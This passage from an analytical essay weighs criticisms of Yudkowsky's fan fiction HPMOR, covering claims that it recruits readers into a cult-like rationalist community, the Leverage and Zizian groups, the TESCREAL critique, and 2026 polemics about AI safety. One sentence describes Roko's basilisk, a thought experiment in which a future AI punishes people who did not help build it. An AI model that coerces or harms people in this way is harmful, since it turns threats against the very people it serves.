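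Trusting Quirrell, by contrast, leads Harry to break a murderer out of prison and keeps him from seeing who is behind the attacks on Hermione. He then helps Quirrell reach the mirror where Dumbledore has set a trap, and Dumbledore ends up sealed outside time. Hermione comes back to life, but Dumbledore has not returned when the book ends. To escape from Voldemort, Harry kills dozens of his followers, including Draco's father and the parents of many classmates. He also leaves bound by the vow that Voldemort forced on him. Elsewhere in the same review, su3su2u1 mentions that the vow stops Harry from sharing the secrets of magic as he had wanted, which is a lasting consequence.

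Other people suffer for most of Harry's mistakes, and his arrogance seldom harms him. This narrower criticism holds up well, although the broader claim that nothing has consequences is false. A LessWrong commenter argued the narrower point at length under the 2025 interview, quoting a review by the web novelist Alexander Wales. In Wales's view, Harry wins by "brutal murder" rather than "by having overcome his flaws". WSCFriedman wrote an essay in reply to Wales and, according to Askwho Casts AI in *Harry Potter And The Methods Of Rationality Is A Disney Movie*, finds a single plot running almost from the beginning, with character growth and a conflict between worldviews. But even Yudkowsky said in 2020 that the climax was probably the story's largest literary flaw, according to a commenter's transcript on *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*. Harry wins by solving a clever puzzle that does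 not carry "the thematic weight of the rest of the book".

Quirrell is nevertheless good evidence that the book does not simply reward contempt for outsiders. He picks out a gifted and lonely boy, shares his low opinion of other people, and draws him into a secret crime. Critics accuse Yudkowsky of doing much the same to his readers, but in the novel the villain does this. Freethought Blogs' reviewer sees Voldemort as a dark reflection of Harry, "with all the intelligence but without the morals", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that intelligence is the book's only virtue. Harry also differs from Voldemort in asking for help. Yudkowsky explained in the comments on the interview that Voldemort had expected a copy of himself and never considered that Harry would report a suspicious whisper to McGonagall.

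Many readers missed the warning or noticed it late. Yudkowsky thought it would be obvious that Quirrell was Voldemort, as the equivalent teacher had been in Rowling's first book, but found that readers had "all kinds of theories". Readers who give up early never reach the reversal. A fan who recommends the book to others says many of them find Harry didactic and always right, because the early chapters do not draw attention to his mistakes.

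### What readers took from him

Reading the text can't show whether people adopted Harry's opinion of everyone else, and surveys of how members arrived don't show it either. The remaining evidence is mostly testimony from people who chose to write about the book.

Some of the evidence fits the critics' argument. The favourable *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality book review* calls Rowling's Harry an "insufferable idiot" by comparison, and the reviewer wonders how he ever took the original seriously. This is contempt, but for a fictional character. The equally enthusiastic *Serendipitous Book Review* (2021) reports a different effect. The reviewer picked up the book because of a tweet about a Mormon who had read it and begun to think more carefully about his own beliefs. They already knew most of the cognitive science in it, but thought the book would have changed how they saw their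 own thinking if they hadn't.

Other readers enjoyed the story and ignored its teaching. The commenter at Freethought Blogs who found Harry too perfect liked him anyway, but skipped whole paragraphs whenever Harry started lecturing. Kaufman described the book as "this is for fun" and said it also made him think.

The comments under the 2025 interview are the most useful evidence because they come from LessWrong, whose readers are the most likely to have absorbed Harry's attitude. One fan was puzzled that anyone thought the book was about rationality conquering everything, because to them it kept showing how bad people are at reasoning, perhaps especially those who think they are good at it. A commenter who had enjoyed the book posted the long attack on Harry in the same thread, and acknowledged that many of the criticisms echoed su3su2u1's. The interviewer thanked the commenter and offered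 to put the questions to Yudkowsky.

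## Does the book lead into a cult or an ideology?

Hostile readers have called the community a cult since at least 2011, though a critic of the hero can get a polite reply there, which few people would expect of a cult. Vice seems to have compared HPMOR with Dianetics only in a headline. Vice's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a page that collects the outlet's articles about him, has a friendlier headline about an author "Who Wants to Make Everyone a Little More Rational". The summaries under the two headlines are nearly identical, and both call the fan base "cult-like", so Vice probably ran its March 2015 interview with Yudkowsky under both headlines.

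Yudkowsky's career has obvious similarities to L. Ron Hubbard's, but Yudkowsky has shared his ideas more openly. Hubbard was a science-fiction writer who published *Dianetics* in 1950 as a way to free the mind from painful memories, and within a few years he founded the Church of Scientology on it. Yudkowsky also wrote popular fiction, and he raised money for workshops on better thinking. Scientologists pay for a long series of courses, and their church keeps its most advanced doctrines from members who have not reached the higher levels. Yudkowsky, however, gave HPMOR and the Sequences away, and he stated his most alarming belief in the title of a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

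### Sandifer and the rationalists

Elizabeth Sandifer, a critic of popular culture, went further in *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, which she was funding through Kickstarter in 2016. Neoreactionaries want to replace democracy with rule by something like a king or a chief executive. The title's basilisk comes from a thought experiment posted on LessWrong, in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. One of the backers, owlectomy (2016), calls the book "philosophy-as-horror" in a short review of the same name and notes that its scope extends to William Blake. Anthea lists it as further reading for the first episode of her podcast about HPMOR.

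Sandifer mentions HPMOR only once in *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, her Eruditorum Press post answering complaints that she was smearing the rationalists, in a sarcastic reference to Yudkowsky's "literary masterpieces". She calls him a "crackpot" with no significant accomplishments in AI, and "basically the leader of a totally amazeballs cult". But she also states that he is not a neoreactionary and has been hostile to the movement's worst beliefs. She says she put him in her book because she "needed someone who wasn't evil", and she counts him as "one of the good guys".

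Sandifer bases her case for a connection on the overlap between the two groups. Mencius Moldbug, the best-known neoreactionary, used to comment on the blog where Yudkowsky got his start, and the investor Peter Thiel backed both men. Former participants said that a significant part of LessWrong had once been openly neoreactionary, so someone who went there from HPMOR could have encountered such ideas. But Sandifer offers no evidence that the group hid anything from newcomers or made it hard to leave. She also says in the same post that she likes crackpots, so her use of "cult" is partly a joke.

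Yudkowsky's response didn't help him. In Eruditorum Press' *Basilisk a Reaction*, Sandifer reports that he told everyone to stop talking about her book and would refer to it only as "CENSORED". Several people in the community reviewed it at length anyway, and she said one of them had "entirely sensible and justifiable reasons" for not liking it.

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* responds to the wider charge without naming Sandifer. He wrote that rationalists are not a religion "any more than everything else is", and that they know how earlier attempts to remake life by reason went wrong. Many rationalists keep public lists of their mistakes, and in a community survey about 20 percent of respondents over 30 had doctorates. This is only a partial defence, because people who know about a danger can still fall into it.

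In the discussion under his essay, one commenter wrote that Yudkowsky wanted to be the pope and the community wanted to let him. Another thought this "much more accurate circa 2010-12", and a third pointed out that Yudkowsky no longer posted on LessWrong. If they are right, he was closest to being a cult leader while he was writing much of HPMOR.

### Dependence on a group

A charge of cult recruitment, as defined earlier, needs evidence of both concealment and dependence. The best evidence about dependence comes from Ozy Brennan, a rationalist who interviewed ten people connected with troubled groups for Asterisk in 2025. Brennan knew some of them well, which made them unusually candid but may also have made Brennan's verdict kinder. Brennan describes the community as a whole as "remarkably functional", but also counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some harmless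 and some not.

Leverage Research, an organisation that tried to build a complete theory of psychology, comes closest to the definition. Its researchers lived together, and it provided their meals and transport and handled their post. Some found themselves helpless in the outside world after they left. Teams kept their work secret from one another, and factions eventually fought each other with occult rituals. But the former members blamed no single wrongdoer, and the secrecy Brennan describes was between teams, not deception of recruits.

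Brennan's article mentions HPMOR once, saying that it and the Sequences both emphasised "the lone hero, standing defiantly against an uncaring world", whereas saving the world mostly involves paperwork and small changes to code. Brennan thinks most rationalists get used to this, but a few want heroism on the scale of the threat, and the troubled groups could make them feel heroic in that way.

Brennan puts more of the blame on the Sequences, which implicitly promise that anyone who learns the art of thinking can join a small elite shaping humanity's future. Several interviewees said the essays create the raw material for a cult. People drawn by the promise often want a trustworthy authority to perfect them and give them a part in the plan. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the groups, said these people "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities".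 su3su2u1 hinted at a similar process, in which readers learn to discount ordinary experts and then trust someone else. Taylor's remark suggests that this does happen to some people, although she was not talking about the novel.

Brennan says Yudkowsky makes a poor cult leader because he keeps his distance from community-building, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages isolation. CFAR, for which he raised money from HPMOR's readers, is a harder case. Brennan says it sometimes blurred the lines between developing lessons, managing people and giving therapy, but that it mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped the techniques that didn't seem to help.

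Recruitment to a cause could also turn out well. Mike Blume moved into Benton House, a shared house meant to recruit talented young rationalists, and got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities.

Nobody knows how many members of the troubled groups had read HPMOR. If there were six groups of 30 people, and the book had drawn in every member, that would be 180 people, fewer than one for every hundred copies of the Russian edition alone. That rate would be low, but the harm could still be terrible. Brennan reports that investigators and others have linked one group, the Zizians, to six violent deaths, and traces the violence to an obscure theory of decision-making under which one should always escalate when threatened. One man accused of murder seems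 to have had little contact with the group's leader beyond reading her blog, so a text can evidently do harm without a commune around it, though in this case the text was her blog rather than HPMOR.

### Becoming a god

Other critics focus more on what rationalists want for everyone else than on how they treat their members. In *Rational Magic* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Tara Isabella Burton, a novelist who writes about religion, calls HPMOR Yudkowsky's "primary medium for recruiting people to his cause". She gives no figures for this and is more interested in what the book promises. Harry "wants to discover the laws of magic and become a god", and he imagines humanity's descendants, spread among the stars, weeping to learn that death ever existed. Burton thinks this hope of becoming more than human is part of rationality's appeal. She finds the same hope among the postrationalists, former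 rationalists and their friends who have turned to ritual, meditation and the occult.

Burton is right about Harry's ambition, and the passage on death is transhumanist, though it doesn't use the word. But Voldemort also wants to live forever, and Yudkowsky makes him the villain. Harry wants everybody to be spared death. He also ends the story under a vow that limits what he may do with his power, which fits poorly with reading the book as praise for becoming a god.

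Burton's interviews also count against the cult charge. Leah Libresco Sargeant, a former CFAR employee, writes regularly about how rationalism led her to Catholicism. A former senior employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism complained that the movement had made people "less interesting and vibrant". These people were disappointed, but they left and were willing to talk to a magazine about it.

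### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, offer a darker history of such hopes. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for seven sets of ideas. Transhumanists want to improve human beings through technology. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of mind, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The last three are rationalism, effective altruism, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

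In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the effort to build artificial general intelligence have their roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Artificial general intelligence is a system meant to match people across most kinds of thinking. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics and place TESCREAL in the second. The first wave tried to control who had children, while the second hopes to improve people through genetic engineering and other technology.

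They say that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build such systems. In their view, the results harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while developers use talk of "safety" to evade accountability. They argue that nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose, unlike one built for a specific job, and they want researchers to work on well-defined tasks instead.

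Neither Gebru nor Torres gives HPMOR much attention. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a reading list from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, includes articles on effective altruism and longtermism but nothing about the novel. Willett and Torres discussed it on their podcast, *Dystopia Now*, in an episode of listeners' questions that also covered end-times stories and how to beat the "tech bros". It is described in the episode notes as "the worst book I've ever heard of". This is a passing insult, and it would be unfair to credit either Gebru or Torres with a theory of how the novel recruits.

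Torres (2025), however, argues in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares hide a "radical transhumanist agenda" behind concern about AI safety. HPMOR is hard to reconcile with this accusation, because Yudkowsky spent five years telling a very large audience about a boy who means to abolish death.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay causes deaths. But both assume that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Such similarities are easier to see from outside, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common.

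Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats people who share some of these premises as if they agreed about everything. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to transform the human body or settle space. This matters for the charge against HPMOR because a label that covers both Yudkowsky and Andreessen is little help in predicting what a reader who joins the rationalists will support.

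Torres and Brennan also disagree about whether the ideas are dangerous. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres accepts that nobody in these movements was calling for pre-emptive violence in 2021. The worry then was that true believers could use their ideas to justify extreme measures, and Torres thinks their money and influence had made that worry more than hypothetical by 2023. Brennan answers that much of the evidence consists of thought experiments, which are common in academic ethics, and that in practice the movements raise funds, lobby governments and coach people to talk to journalists.

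Brennan is less persuasive about nuclear war. Yudkowsky supports a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing AI, even those with nuclear weapons. Brennan replies that governments have weighed such risks since 1945, and that the AI moratorium Torres favours would also need to be backed by force. Both points are fair, but they show only that Yudkowsky is not alone in considering such measures, and people can understand the proposal correctly and still find it extreme.

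Brennan notes that most of the harm from climate change will also fall on people not yet born, and that large effective altruist funders support charities for people alive now as well. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years has reason to worry about it, even without considering the trillions who might live later.

Brennan concentrates on Torres's articles and doesn't answer the argument about eugenics. The charge would be serious if eugenicist attitudes still shape what people build, but showing that requires evidence about the present as well as a history of the ideas. DAIR's own reading list includes an article on how eugenics shaped statistics. Francis Galton and Ronald Fisher promoted eugenics, yet scientists use the methods they invented every day and don't reject a regression because of Galton's opinions.

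### The charge in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning in a post that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. The post drew more than a hundred million views within a day. Ian Duncan (2026) responded with *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a polemic about the people behind such warnings. Duncan, a software engineer, wrote it for friends and family who have never been near Silicon Valley.

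He lists "A Harry Potter fanfic used as a recruiting pipeline" among the strange things he found, along with workshops that former participants call coercive and the sect linked to six deaths. Appearing alongside these makes the novel look more sinister than it would alone. He also describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where nearly 500 people heard readings and a choir as the lights were dimmed to symbolise humanity's future. Its organiser has called himself a "village priest". The ceremony clearly resembles a religious one, but the organisers were not hiding it, since Burton had attended a similar ceremony in New York as a reporter in 2018.

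Readers objected that Duncan was attacking people instead of their arguments. A month later, in *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026) replied that some advocates of AI safety ask the public to trust them to keep AI safe, and that anyone who asks for trust should expect "a reference check". He treats the claim that AI will probably kill everyone as a separate matter, and agrees to argue it on its merits.

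Duncan's best evidence on trust is CFAR's admission that it had lent legitimacy to a man facing credible allegations of abuse and had not responded adequately. An institution's failure to protect people is a good reason to ask who would oversee it if it had more power, but having read HPMOR at 15 is no reason to doubt anyone's judgement. Duncan also doubts that anyone in such a small world can provide independent oversight. Someone who works with 150 people at each of four jobs has 600 colleagues, and if each of them has 600 more, that makes 360,000, about the size of the Bay Area's engineering workforce. He admits that this ignores how much these groups of colleagues overlap.

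Duncan is less careful when he assesses the risk itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than one in ten. Duncan dismisses such figures as "vibes with a percent sign", because there is no base rate to check them against. Yet he treats extinction by AI, like a planet-killing asteroid, as too improbable to base policy on. Astronomers can estimate the odds of an impact from craters and surveys of the sky. If there is no similar evidence for AI, Duncan needs to defend his claim that extinction is improbable as much as Hubinger needs to defend his estimate.

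SE Gyges (2026) makes no such distinction in the October polemic *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*. Gyges concludes that "These people shouldn't make policy", partly because a "fan fiction author" is at the centre of their movement. Gyges says the people involved have to hide this, and that everyone else in AI safety is in effect a smokescreen. But Gyges also calls Yudkowsky "provably, publicly influential" and says his influence is easy to deny because it "seems so insane", not because anyone has hidden it.

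Gyges's evidence for that influence also has little to do with the novel. Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who could fund them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman credited him with getting many people interested in advanced AI. The phrase "fan fiction author" is meant to make Yudkowsky sound ridiculous and has no bearing on whether he is right.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

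Someone may come to believe a true thing for a silly reason. A student who first heard of AI risk from Harry Potter fan fiction could still be right about it, just as a chemist who took up the subject because she liked explosions may do good chemistry. Anyone who wants to refute the student has to address the argument itself. Enthusiasts who think a clever novel makes its author's other opinions more likely to be true have to address it too.

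Origins do matter when people cite the agreement of many experts as evidence. Suppose n people estimate the chance of a catastrophe, their errors are about the same size, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. A hundred estimates are therefore only as precise as about two independent ones if the correlation is 0.5, and about nine if it is 0.1.

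Nobody has measured how strongly AI safety researchers' views are correlated, and a shared introduction to the subject does not determine it. Two olympiad winners may read HPMOR at 16 and then spend ten years testing AI systems, changing their minds as the results come in. What they learn in those years is partly independent evidence. But a reader who followed the book to LessWrong and thought the arguments about AI were poor probably went into other work, so a survey of people who work on AI safety will miss that reader's disagreement.

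Agreement from outside the community should therefore count for more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spent decades working on the neural networks behind modern AI before they warned in 2023 that it could threaten humanity's survival. They were not wholly independent either, since Yudkowsky and others had by then publicly argued this for many years. Still, reading fan fiction as teenagers cannot explain their worries.

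Critics of HPMOR should discount their own claims in the same way. Burton called the book a means of recruiting in the spring of 2023, 404 Media called it a recruiting tool that November, and Duncan called it a recruiting pipeline in 2026. Burton cited nothing for the claim, and if the later writers picked it up from the earlier ones, the three together provide little more evidence than Burton alone.
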